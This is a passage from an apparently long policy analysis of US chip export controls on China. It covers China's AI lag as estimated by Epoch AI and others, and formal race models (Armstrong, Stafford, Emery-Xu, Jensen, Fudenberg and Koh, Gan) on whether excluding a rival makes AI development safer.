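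DeepSeek probably would not have put this work into Huawei's chips without the controls, but a lack of alternatives was not its only motive. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Liang told the leaked investor meeting he was buying from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry. It also reports from the meeting that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, about 1.5 per cent of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Liang said larger internet companies needed the chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

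### A published gain also helps the leader

DeepSeek publishes its methods and lets anyone download its models, so American companies can use what it discovers. Amodei expects them to put the savings into better models instead of spending less. In a simplified example from his essay, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 per cent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 per cent and a $100 million model solves 60 per cent. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points.

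Suppose that an American company spends $100 million and a Chinese one $20 million, and that the Chinese company finds a way to make every dollar go four times as far:

| | American score | Chinese score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 60 | 46 | 14 |
| Only the Chinese company uses it | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| Both companies use it | 72 | 58 | 14 |

The Chinese company nearly catches up while only it has the method. Once the American company adopts the method too, the gap in scores returns to what it was before. But the Chinese company keeps its 12 extra points and reaches a score of 58 without buying more chips. An efficiency gain can therefore help China reach a given level of AI sooner without bringing it any closer to the United States.

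The result changes if the American company already had an equivalent method and had kept it secret. It would then have started at 72, with a lead of 26 points, and the Chinese company's discovery would permanently cut that lead to 14. Liang's estimate that Chinese laboratories needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones suggests that some of DeepSeek's progress came from discovering methods that American companies already had and had kept secret.

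## Have the controls brought China's frontier AI forward or set it back?

Chinese AI models have been about seven months behind the best American ones on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI. How much of that lag the controls caused depends on how far behind China would have been without them, but the lag's size, history and likely causes narrow the possibilities.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

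Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its researchers have compared Chinese models with American ones, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. These comparisons overlap because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry looked only at cyber abilities. So did the UK government's AI Security Institute, although NDTV reported its result as if it applied to AI abilities in general. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests, eight with private questions and nine with public ones.

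| Measured by | Comparison | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 (from 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| AI Security Institute | Open-weight and closed models, cyber only | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AI Security Institute | Open-weight and closed models, cyber only | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
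| Barry | Open-weight and closed models, cyber only | Late 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public tests | Before June 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, private tests | Before June 2026 | 8 to 10 |

Epoch AI's general estimates differ partly because it uses different definitions of catching up. To compare the two countries, it takes the best Chinese model on each day and counts back to the last day when the leading American model scored no higher, ignoring differences of up to one point. For open-weight models it uses a more lenient test, which allows for uncertainty in the scores. It recalculates the scores many times from resampled test results, and an open model has caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the 2026 lag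 for open models rose from four months to six.

The difference between public and private tests is more worrying, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* quotes Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who thinks Chinese labs "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to. A US government study in May 2026 found a gap similar to the one on private tests.

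Comparing release dates also understates China's lag, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to Epoch AI's estimate of seven months for this reason. The general lag is therefore probably closer to eight or nine months than to the three or four in some headlines.

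Percentages are less useful for measuring the gap. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported that the American lead had shrunk to 2.7 per cent by March 2026. The top American model scored 1,503 and the top Chinese model 1,464 on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Arena scores have no natural zero, so dividing the 39-point difference by about 1,500 gives little idea of the size of the lead.

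### Did the lag grow when Washington tightened the controls?

China's lag behind the frontier shows no clear pattern in relation to the controls. Epoch AI's index begins in January 2023, so it can't show whether the lag changed after the October 2022 rules. The longest lag, 14 months, came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, but seven of those months had passed before the October 2023 rule appeared.

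In 2024 analysts at the bank Jefferies expected the gap between U.S. and Chinese AI to "at least stay, if not expand", according to Quartz's *The gap between AI development in the U.S. and China could 'expand'*. Instead, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Washington had restricted high-bandwidth memory only a month earlier, too late to help or hinder R1.

The lag seemed to grow again after Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025, but this depends on very small differences in score. OpenAI released o3 that same month, and by Epoch AI's first count no Chinese model had passed it by late December. In that count, the best Chinese model on 1 December was 1.5 points behind o3, which gives a lag of seven and a half months under the one-point rule. The revised scores in Epoch AI's May 2026 table put DeepSeek's V3.2 only 0.8 points behind o3, so the same rule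 cuts the lag on that date to about four months.

The estimates also change when companies release new models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, ranked Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026, but it had fallen to ninth by September because American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

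Even a precise measure might not jump after each rule, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips, and Washington has usually introduced another rule by the time such stocks run down. In November 2023, a month after the controls tightened, Tencent's president Martin Lau said his company had "enough chips" to develop its Hunyuan model, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions*.

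### What a steady lag conceals

American progress sped up during these years. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then by 20 points in the slightly shorter period to GPT-5 in August 2025. A Chinese developer that stayed seven months behind throughout would have trailed by about 2 points at the earlier pace and 10 at the later one, even though its own progress had also become five times as fast.

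A lag of this kind also measures the time since American models reached the level Chinese models are at now, not the time China needs to reach today's American level. If Chinese developers lose access to chips and work at half the pace, they will take twice as long to make the same progress.

Chinese developers have kept up with much less hardware. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and their share had been falling. An earlier count by ChinaTalk, which included smuggled and rented chips, put the Chinese share at roughly a seventh. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as leading Chinese ones, even counting rented chips.

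ChinaTalk reports that the Institute for Progress has tried to explain why the lag is not longer. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, a 16-fold computing advantage should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese developers recover 6.5 of those months by distilling American models. ChinaTalk suspects that following close behind also helps in other ways. For example, datasets and training exercises that an American company buys at a high price can cost far less a few months later, and by then everyone knows which research ideas worked.

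The 6.5-month estimate relies on scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's own distillation experiments with R1, so it could be well off. But the general idea is plausible and would explain why the lag has stayed fairly steady. If Chinese models improve partly by learning from each new American one, as CNAS (2026) also argues, their progress follows the American schedule and is weaker evidence of the chip shortage's effect. Anthropic, which competes with these developers, goes further and calls the controls "incredibly successful", saying that talent, loopholes and distillation explain why China is close behind.

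The controls explain only part of the gap in computing power. Kyle Chan, testifying to a US House committee in April 2026, blamed both the controls and a shortage of capital, particularly at start-ups. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Most of the six could not have afforded to match American spending even if Nvidia had been free to sell to them.

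### What companies expected after November 2026

Chinese executives became much gloomier after the remote-access rule of 16 November 2026. Two days later Lau told analysts that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably slow the development of Tencent's next model. He also expected the rule to speed up China's own chip industry in the longer run. The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue* adds that Tencent's cloud business mostly runs finished models, for which it can use Chinese chips, so the damage was to training.

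Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the next day that the company could scale back its long-term data centre target, according to The Straits Times. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* describes Alibaba as still working out the consequences. Wu has also said that the company's shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years, and Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary.

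Smaller laboratories are more exposed. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu are unprofitable and must keep releasing new models to attract investors. An analyst at the financial-services firm Morningstar told the Hindustan Times that for them "stalling out is an existential risk". Zhipu has already delayed releases, according to a Reuters report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

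Part of the loss is computing power that Chinese firms were about to gain. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected the amount they could rent abroad to nearly triple during 2027, to the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips. Lenders have since paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance.

Lau reassured investors in 2023 but warned them this time, which is good evidence that the rule was a bigger setback than the 2023 one, though it doesn't show how many months of delay the rule will cause. An executive who expects a delay has some reason to blame Washington, but a warning was not an obvious way to support Tencent's share price, which had fallen the day before.

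Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to nine months. In late November Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's leading model 65 points and the best Chinese model 47. The rule cannot have caused that gap, since developers had trained both models before feeling its effects. Artificial Analysis had also recently changed its tests. If the lag does grow in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the rule contributed, because American companies have been making distillation harder at the same time. Anthropic says early evidence suggests it has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent.

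### When could extra effort outweigh the lost chips?

Many supporters of the controls accept that they will not work forever. James Sanders of CNAS told The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, that China will probably build a fully domestic AI chip industry eventually. Refusing to sell it chips would then achieve little. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, another Washington research group, said in the same article that the controls buy time. Neither man thinks that unrestricted sales would have kept China dependent on American technology.

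A simple calculation shows how a policy could delay China at first and speed it up later. Suppose that the loss of chips delays Chinese frontier AI by D months, and that the extra effort provoked by the controls wins back g months for every year that they last. After t years, the net delay is:

D − g × t

The answer is positive if China reaches a given level later than it would have without controls, and negative if it gets there earlier.

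The Institute for Progress's estimate provides a rough way to choose D. An advantage of 16 times is four doublings, so if it produces a lead of 13 months, each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. The table uses that figure with two invented sets of assumptions, counting from October 2022:

- **Large loss, slow gain.** Without the controls, Chinese laboratories would have four times as much computing power as they do, so D is 6.5 months. Extra effort wins back half a month a year.
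- **Small loss, fast gain.** They would have only twice as much, so D is 3.25 months. Extra effort wins back one month a year.

| Date | Large loss, slow gain | Small loss, fast gain |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 5.5 months later | 1.25 months later |
| October 2027 | 4 months later | 1.75 months earlier |
| October 2032 | 1.5 months later | 6.75 months earlier |
| Break-even | October 2035 | January 2026 |

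The break-even date is D/g years after the start. Whether denial delays China or speeds it up therefore depends on how much computing power its labs would otherwise have had, how much useful extra effort the controls provoke, and when the AI that matters arrives.

The big companies have probably lost substantial computing power to the controls, because they have money to spend on chips. Tencent's capital expenditure was 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Start-ups that could not have afforded many more chips have lost less. Leaks in the controls had also limited the loss of computing power, but the November rule should increase it.

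Extra effort has so far brought only small gains at the frontier. Leading Chinese developers still train mainly on Nvidia chips, and most of DeepSeek's efficiency methods would have been worth inventing without the controls. The gains may grow faster than the linear rate in the formula once Chinese factories can make good chips in large numbers, but they could stay small for years if those factories never get the machines they need.

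The answer also depends on how much Chinese developers can copy. If they can recover half of any loss by learning from American models, D in the first set falls from 6.5 months to 3.25, and the break-even date moves from 2035 to 2029. Stricter limits on distillation would move that date later again.

The first set of assumptions is closer to the truth on present evidence. The second implies that by early 2026 the controls had already made Chinese frontier AI better than it would have been without them, but it is hard to find three months of progress that developers made because of them. The controls have more likely set China back by several months, and the November rule will probably add to the delay in 2027.

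What happens in the 2030s is much less certain, and people's views of the controls depend heavily on whether they think that decade will matter. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that China cannot produce its own computing power quickly enough to make a difference by 2027. Anthropic expects transformative AI, meaning systems that vastly change the economy and society, by 2028. If that is right, a policy that delays China until 2030 has succeeded, but if such systems are 15 years away, the same policy may have helped China build the industry it needs to compete for them.

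### Is Beijing trying to build AGI first?

How much effort the controls provoke depends on what Beijing wants. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, CSIS's Harithas treats them as part of a contest to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. But much of China's official policy aims to put AI to use. Chan told Congress that the government's 2017 AI plan and its newer "AI Plus" programme aim to integrate AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government services. In the state-run Global Times, the telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang accepted that the gap between the two countries' top models could last for some time, but argued that China could match or beat the United States at making AI cheap and widely available.

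Chinese officials might play down their interest in AGI, so their decisions about chips are better evidence than what they say. A government determined to reach AGI as soon as possible would probably have let in the 600,000 H200s that Beijing held up in Hong Kong. Beijing seems to have valued a protected market for Chinese chips more than faster progress at its AI laboratories.

Chinese companies are competing more openly for the frontier. When Elon Musk predicted in June 2026 that China would match the best American model of the time by early 2027, Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie replied that it "won't take that long". This boast is weak evidence of a national plan. Qian complains in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American claims about China catching up often mistake ambitions for achievements.

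A government that is not racing has more room to speed up than one already doing all it can. China's chips are spread over many companies, and Harithas expects Beijing to concentrate enough of them for at least one laboratory to keep up with the Americans. Suppose a laboratory has a tenth of the country's AI computing power and the government raises its share to half. Its supply would grow fivefold without any new chip factories. That is 2.3 doublings, and at 3.25 months each they are worth about seven and a half months, more than the 6.5-month delay in the first set of assumptions.

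In practice the gain would be smaller, because the chips are of different makes and in different places, and other Chinese developers would lose what the favoured one gained. There was little sign of such an order by early December 2026, and analysts still expected Chinese companies to compete with one another for scarce chips.

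## What do race models say about excluding a rival?

The chip controls have probably widened the American lead by several months. Supporters hope the leader will use some of the extra time to work on safety, while critics fear the follower will skimp on safety to catch up. Game theorists have modeled how rivals in such a race respond to each other. Most of these models don't include export controls, so applying them to China requires deciding which of their quantities would change if it were excluded.

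### How much safety a leader can afford

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. They published a journal version in 2016, and much of the later work builds on it. The model works as follows:

- **Capability (c)** is how fast a team could build the AI if it took no precautions.
- **Safety level (s)** runs from 0 to 1. If the team wins, its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.
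- **Score** is c − s, because precautions slow a team down. The team with the highest score wins, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.
- **Enmity (e)** is how much worse a team considers a rival's safe victory than its own. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At an enmity of 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

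Take two teams that know each other's capability, and let Δ be the capability gap between them. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the other does. The most safety that the leader can afford follows in four steps:

1. Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. If the follower accepts defeat, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader's AI works, so it can expect (1 − e)s.
2. The follower starts Δ behind. To overtake, it must cut its own safety level to just below s − Δ. It would then win and could expect almost s − Δ.
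3. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.
4. A leader that sets its safety level above Δ/e will lose the race. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the most it can afford is min(1, Δ/e).

Armstrong and colleagues give this formula with a one-sentence justification. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) reach the same formula as a special case of a more general model in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. They also find that the follower's safety level is 1 − e times the leader's. At that level, the follower is so close behind that a leader that is not already completely safe would lose the race if it took any further precaution.

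Suppose the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. The leader can maintain a safety level of at most 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If it tried 0.8, the follower could expect a payoff of 0.4 from losing but almost 0.5 from cutting its own safety and winning.

Exclusion might widen the gap to 0.4 but raise enmity to 0.9. The leader could then maintain a safety level of only 0.4/0.9 = 0.44, and the chance of disaster would rise to 56 per cent even though the leader was further ahead. The follower's safety level would fall from 0.3 to 0.04. This does no harm in the model, but only because a losing team never finishes its AI.

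| Gap (Δ) | Safety at enmity 0.5 | Safety at enmity 0.7 | Safety at enmity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

Exclusion makes the leader safer only if it increases the gap by a larger factor than it increases enmity. In the example, the gap grew by a third and enmity by four fifths. Keeping safety at 0.6 with an enmity of 0.9 would have required a gap of 0.54. Once the gap is large enough for the leader to choose complete safety, widening it further makes the leader no safer.

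Nobody has measured these quantities for the United States and China, but the gap roughly corresponds to a length of time. A gap of 1 equals the speed that a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If complete precautions took two years, an eight-month lead would be a gap of about 0.33. If they took six months, the same lead would be a gap of more than 1, and the leader could take complete precautions at any enmity up to 1. Part of the disagreement about exclusion is therefore about how long it takes to make AI safe.

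### What would exclusion do to enmity?

Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same level of enmity, but their derivation uses only the follower's. With China as the follower, the result depends on how bad Beijing expects an American victory to be, and hostility in Washington matters only if it changes that expectation. Emery-Xu and colleagues say enmity can be high because two states are already rivals, or because the technology would let the winner badly harm the loser. Export controls could affect both of these sources of enmity. A government that cannot buy advanced chips may doubt that the United States would share the benefits of anything more powerful.

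In the example, exclusion also leaves the leader worse off, because its expected payoff equals its safety level, which falls from 0.6 to 0.44. A government that cares mainly about relative power might exclude its rival anyway. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures rivalry, so anything that holds the rival back counts as a gain. But the formula is little help in predicting how exclusion affects safety, because changing ψ does not change how much a state gains from its own speed, and the formula leaves out the value of avoiding a disaster.

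A leader could try to lower enmity while still withholding chips. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to Armstrong's model a promise by the winning company to give part of its profits to good causes, which makes losing less bad. If the winner gives away a share τ of its profits, and the loser considers those gifts d times as bad as a disaster, the promise multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

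With half the prize given away and d at 0.4, enmity falls from 0.9 to 0.56. At a gap of 0.4, the leader can then maintain a safety level of 0.71, up from 0.6 before exclusion. But the follower would have to believe the promise to share the prize, and Beijing already has trouble trusting American offers to sell it chips.

The model also applies to alliances, which reduce the number of teams and so usually reduce risk. When teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's average safety level is μ/(e(n + 1)), where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ, the highest capability a team can have, is less than e. If two of three teams merge, n + 1 falls from four to three and average safety rises by a third. But if the merger also raises enmity between the two remaining teams by more than a third, the race becomes more dangerous than before. Armstrong and colleagues recommend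 joint projects partly because they expect them to reduce enmity, but a project that excludes the main rival may not do so.

### Followers who gamble

In Armstrong's model, a follower is dangerous only if it wins, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), either state can cause a disaster at any time. Two states progress through three levels of knowledge about a technology. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. The most advanced version it can build gives it the best chance of winning but also the greatest chance of disaster. A less capable version is safer because the state understands it better. A state at the third level can deploy without risk. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing reduces the loser's utility by e, which is less than 1.

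Imagine a laggard that is sure to lose if it waits. (In the full model it has some chance of catching up.) If it deploys now, it wins with probability w, causes a disaster with probability d and otherwise loses anyway. Waiting costs it e, and gambling costs it d + (1 − w − d)e on average. The laggard should therefore gamble if:

e(w + d) > d

Suppose the laggard has a 10 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the left side is 0.15, so the laggard waits. At 0.9 it is 0.27, so the laggard gambles, even though disaster is twice as likely as victory. At that level of enmity, waiting becomes the better choice only if exclusion cuts the laggard's chance of winning to about 2 per cent.

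Stafford and colleagues prove a result of similar form. They multiply enmity by the chance that the laggard's best technology ends the race, in victory or disaster. When this product is above a certain threshold, the laggard gambles, and a race between a leader and a laggard is more dangerous than a close one. At moderate values below the threshold, the laggard waits, and a close race is more dangerous. Their proof assumes some limits on the risks and the pace of progress, but they found the same pattern in simulations over a wide range of other values.

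Catching up can make a state more careful because it can then get the same performance from an AI system that it understands better. A lagging state that takes risks can also make the leader less careful, since the leader may deploy early to win before the other state causes a disaster.

In this model, exclusion is most dangerous when it is only partly effective, because a laggard that can no longer hope to win safely but can still build something powerful has the most reason to gamble. Stafford and colleagues suggest that other countries could reduce the risk by helping such a laggard catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard stops competing. They think reducing enmity may work better than either.

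In their model, denying a rival chips but sharing safety research with it can also backfire. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most advanced version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 per cent. Above that level, the laggard may hold back. Research that lowered the risk from just above 17 per cent to just below it could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. This is less of a concern when enmity is high, because states are then more likely to deploy the riskier version anyway, so making it safer helps.

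### Followers who give up

Some economic models of companies racing for a patent support excluding a rival, because a company that falls behind can become discouraged. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, trace this idea to papers from the 1980s in which firms watch and respond to each other's progress. Stafford and colleagues also cite later models in which a large gap can discourage the follower.

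The basic reason is that a company pays for research whether or not it wins, so it should continue only if its chance of winning multiplied by the value of the prize is greater than the cost of continuing. If the prize is worth 100 and continuing costs 20, it should give up when its chance falls below 20 per cent. Export controls lower the follower's chance of winning and also raise its costs, because it has to pay more for worse chips.

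A company that gives up on a patent loses only the prize and what it has already spent, but a state may also expect to suffer if its rival wins. If winning is worth 100 to the state and defeat would leave it 100 worse off, the difference between the two is 200, and it should continue until its chance of winning falls below 10 per cent. Exclusion is meant to discourage a follower, but it can keep the follower in the race by making defeat look worse.

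China also has commercial reasons to keep developing AI, whoever wins the race. It might stop trying to match the most advanced American models and still build the industry it would need to try again later.

The period before a follower gives up may be especially dangerous. Stafford and colleagues expect states to cut the most corners around that point, because a little extra speed then makes the most difference, but they did not model this.

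A leader might instead offer the laggard something in return for stopping. In Stafford and Trager (2022), *The IAEA Solution*, also a preliminary draft, the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Regular payments would work less well because the leader would have no reason to keep paying once it was far enough ahead, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Shared knowledge lets the laggard resume the race if the leader breaks its promise.

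When both the near-term benefits of AI and the stakes of being first are high, such a deal is possible only if the laggard is close enough to threaten the leader. Excluding the laggard very successfully could therefore leave the leader with no reason to make a deal.

### What the rivals know about each other

Exclusion may also make both sides more secretive, so neither can tell how far ahead or behind it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues compared races in which states know each other's capabilities with races in which each knows only its own.

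When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, because each state can see that cutting safety slightly might win the race. When capabilities are private, the danger comes from weak states that suspect they are behind. A large gap is therefore safer if the follower can see it, and a small gap is safer if neither side can. The paper's example is American missile development in the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

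In the model, openness is safer overall unless small leads are very likely to decide the race. Luck plays a part, so the state with the higher score does not always win. At an enmity of 0.9, secrecy becomes safer only once a lead of 0.3 in score gives a state about an 86 per cent chance of winning.

Exclusion probably creates a large gap that neither side can see clearly, and the follower may then take more risk than the true gap would justify. Washington could reduce this danger by showing Beijing how far ahead American developers are, but that would backfire if the lead turned out to be small.

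Emery-Xu and colleagues also allow for disasters caused by the loser's tests. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so it chooses a lower level of safety. When states know neither their own capabilities nor their rival's, and the winner and loser contribute equally to the risk, each state chooses 75 per cent (at an enmity of 0.5) or 55 per cent (at 0.9) of the safety level it would choose if only the winner could cause a disaster. These figures assume that the states would not otherwise have been completely safe. If Chinese systems could cause a disaster without being the most advanced, a larger American lead would give less protection than Armstrong's formula implies.

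### Making compute more expensive

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) contains the model that comes closest to representing an export control. In it, each developer buys compute and divides it between making its system perform better and making it safer. Chip controls act partly like a price rise, because Chinese developers can still get compute but have to pay more for it.

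In the model, a system's safety, expressed as the odds of avoiding a disaster, rises with the compute spent on safety and falls as the system becomes more capable:

- Performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β
- Safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B are constants. The larger θ is, the harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the extra compute raises safety by 19% if θ is 0.5 and lowers it by 16% if θ is 1.5. A higher price for everyone therefore improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β, which means that performance grows faster than developers' ability to control it.

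An export control raises the price of compute for only one side. Jensen and colleagues kept one developer's price fixed and lowered the other's. Unless θ was small, safety fell at first. But as the lowered price approached zero, the chance of avoiding a disaster approached 100 per cent, because the favoured developer was so far ahead that it could put its cheap compute into safety. This implies that raising the price for one side can make the race safer over part of the price range, by keeping that side too far behind to compete closely.

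In one race model where developers differ in skill, subsidising the more productive developer is better than helping the weaker one catch up if more capable systems are much harder to make safe, because evenly matched rivals cut corners on safety. A small advantage reduces the danger less reliably than a very large one, and some subsidies increase it.

This model is the most favourable to exclusion, partly because it leaves out enmity and does not let developers leave the race. A losing developer gets the same payoff whoever wins, so a price rise cannot increase enmity. The model therefore shows what happens when a rival has less compute, but not how the rival's resentment at being denied it would change the result.

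### Sharing the risk of disaster

Two models from late 2026 examine how fast rivals develop AI when a disaster would harm them all. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can each develop AI at any speed from a complete pause to a maximum. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a slower, fixed speed. When the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that depends on the size of the gap. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

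Both firms do better by moving at the speed of safety research than by racing if the risk is high enough. For example, suppose that racing together would increase their profits by 10 per cent a year, and that safety research moves at half the maximum speed. Racing then adds 5 percentage points a year to profit growth, so the slower pace is better for both if racing brings an effective risk of disaster of more than 5 per cent a year. A firm might still want to break away, because its profits grow faster if it advances alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race if the risk is low, always slow down in a certain way if it is high, and could do either in between. (These results are for strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions.)

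When firms do slow down, the leader advances to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until safety research or the follower catches up. The follower keeps racing but adds no risk while it is behind, because risk depends only on the more advanced firm's position. The model gives both firms the same maximum speed, but if exclusion slowed the follower, the leader could pause for longer without losing its lead. This is the best argument for exclusion on safety grounds, but it only works if the leader pauses. If the leader thinks the risk is low, it will race however far ahead it is.

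Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes it harder for firms to keep to a slow pace, because a firm that speeds up in secret can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Exclusion could therefore give the leader more time but make it less willing to go slowly.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the harm from racing. In the model, three American-style labs start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and develop it until it surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If they all keep to the same limit on the share of compute they spend on capability research, it takes 69 months and the chance is about 4 per cent.

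The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions from an AI Futures Project scenario. Gan then chose how strongly the labs compete so that they would race at that speed. The model is therefore more useful for comparing policies than for predicting a catastrophe. In the model, restraint by a single lab achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. The same would probably be true of a group of allies that slowed down without China.

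In Gan's model, labs would also slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their findings immediately, because none could get ahead. Sharing research this way is almost the opposite of excluding a rival. Gan acknowledges that real labs publish with delays and keep some research private.

Gan's equations give a rough idea of how much time exclusion could buy. Compute grows over time, so a lab with less of it is slower, but not in proportion. Suppose that two labs start with equally capable AI and that their computing power grows at the same rate:

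| Computing power compared with the leader | Months to finish | Leader's advantage in months |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 18 | 0 |
| One quarter | 27 | 9 |
| One sixteenth | 37 | 19 |

The last row roughly matches the position of leading Chinese laboratories, though the controls are only part of the reason they are there. Even if the American leader used the whole 19 months to slow down, it would finish in 37 months, just over half the 69 months under a common rule. It would have less time if the follower could copy its methods.

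The extra time is also less useful if the follower remains dangerous after the leader finishes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper on restraint between countries, assumes that the winner's AI ends the risk from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, the probability of catastrophe is often much higher.

### Why the models disagree

| Model | What happens when a rival is excluded |
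|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The leader becomes safer if the gap grows by a larger factor than enmity, and otherwise less safe |
| Stafford and colleagues | A capable follower with high enmity gambles, while a weak follower or one with moderate enmity waits |
| Patent races | A distant follower gives up |
| Stafford and Trager | A very large gap can make a deal impossible when the stakes are high |
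| Emery-Xu and colleagues | A large gap reduces risk if the follower can see it, but less so if it is hidden |
| Jensen and colleagues | A very large compute advantage makes the race safer, while a small one may not |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The leader can pause for longer, but will not do so if it thinks the risk is low |
| Gan | Restraint by the remaining group achieves only part of what a common rule would |

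The models differ mainly on whether exclusion changes how much the follower has to lose. In the patent-race argument and in Jensen and colleagues' model, exclusion only takes resources away, so enough of it works. It also works in Armstrong's model if enmity stays fixed, because any increase in the gap then lets the leader be at least as safe as before. Exclusion is dangerous in that model only if it also makes the leader's victory look worse. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the follower's starting point matters too. If enmity is already high, pushing a capable rival further behind can be dangerous even if the rival does not become more hostile.

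China is closer to the capable laggard, whose behaviour depends on enmity, than to the discouraged follower, because its best models are less than a year behind and its government has kept supporting the chip industry. Beijing's reluctance to let in Nvidia's H200 suggests that it does not yet see losing the race to AGI as disastrous. If so, exclusion is less likely to provoke a gamble now than if Chinese leaders came to believe that the winner could dominate the loser. An American policy of keeping the largest possible lead gives them some reason to believe this.

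## Has denial weakened safety work in China or in the United States?

American testers have found some leading Chinese AI models far easier to misuse than American ones. Denial might have led Chinese laboratories to do less safety work, but they might have done little even with more chips. American developers have been ahead since at least 2023, so their conduct offers some evidence of whether companies with a lead use it to be more careful.

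### Safety rules and testing in China

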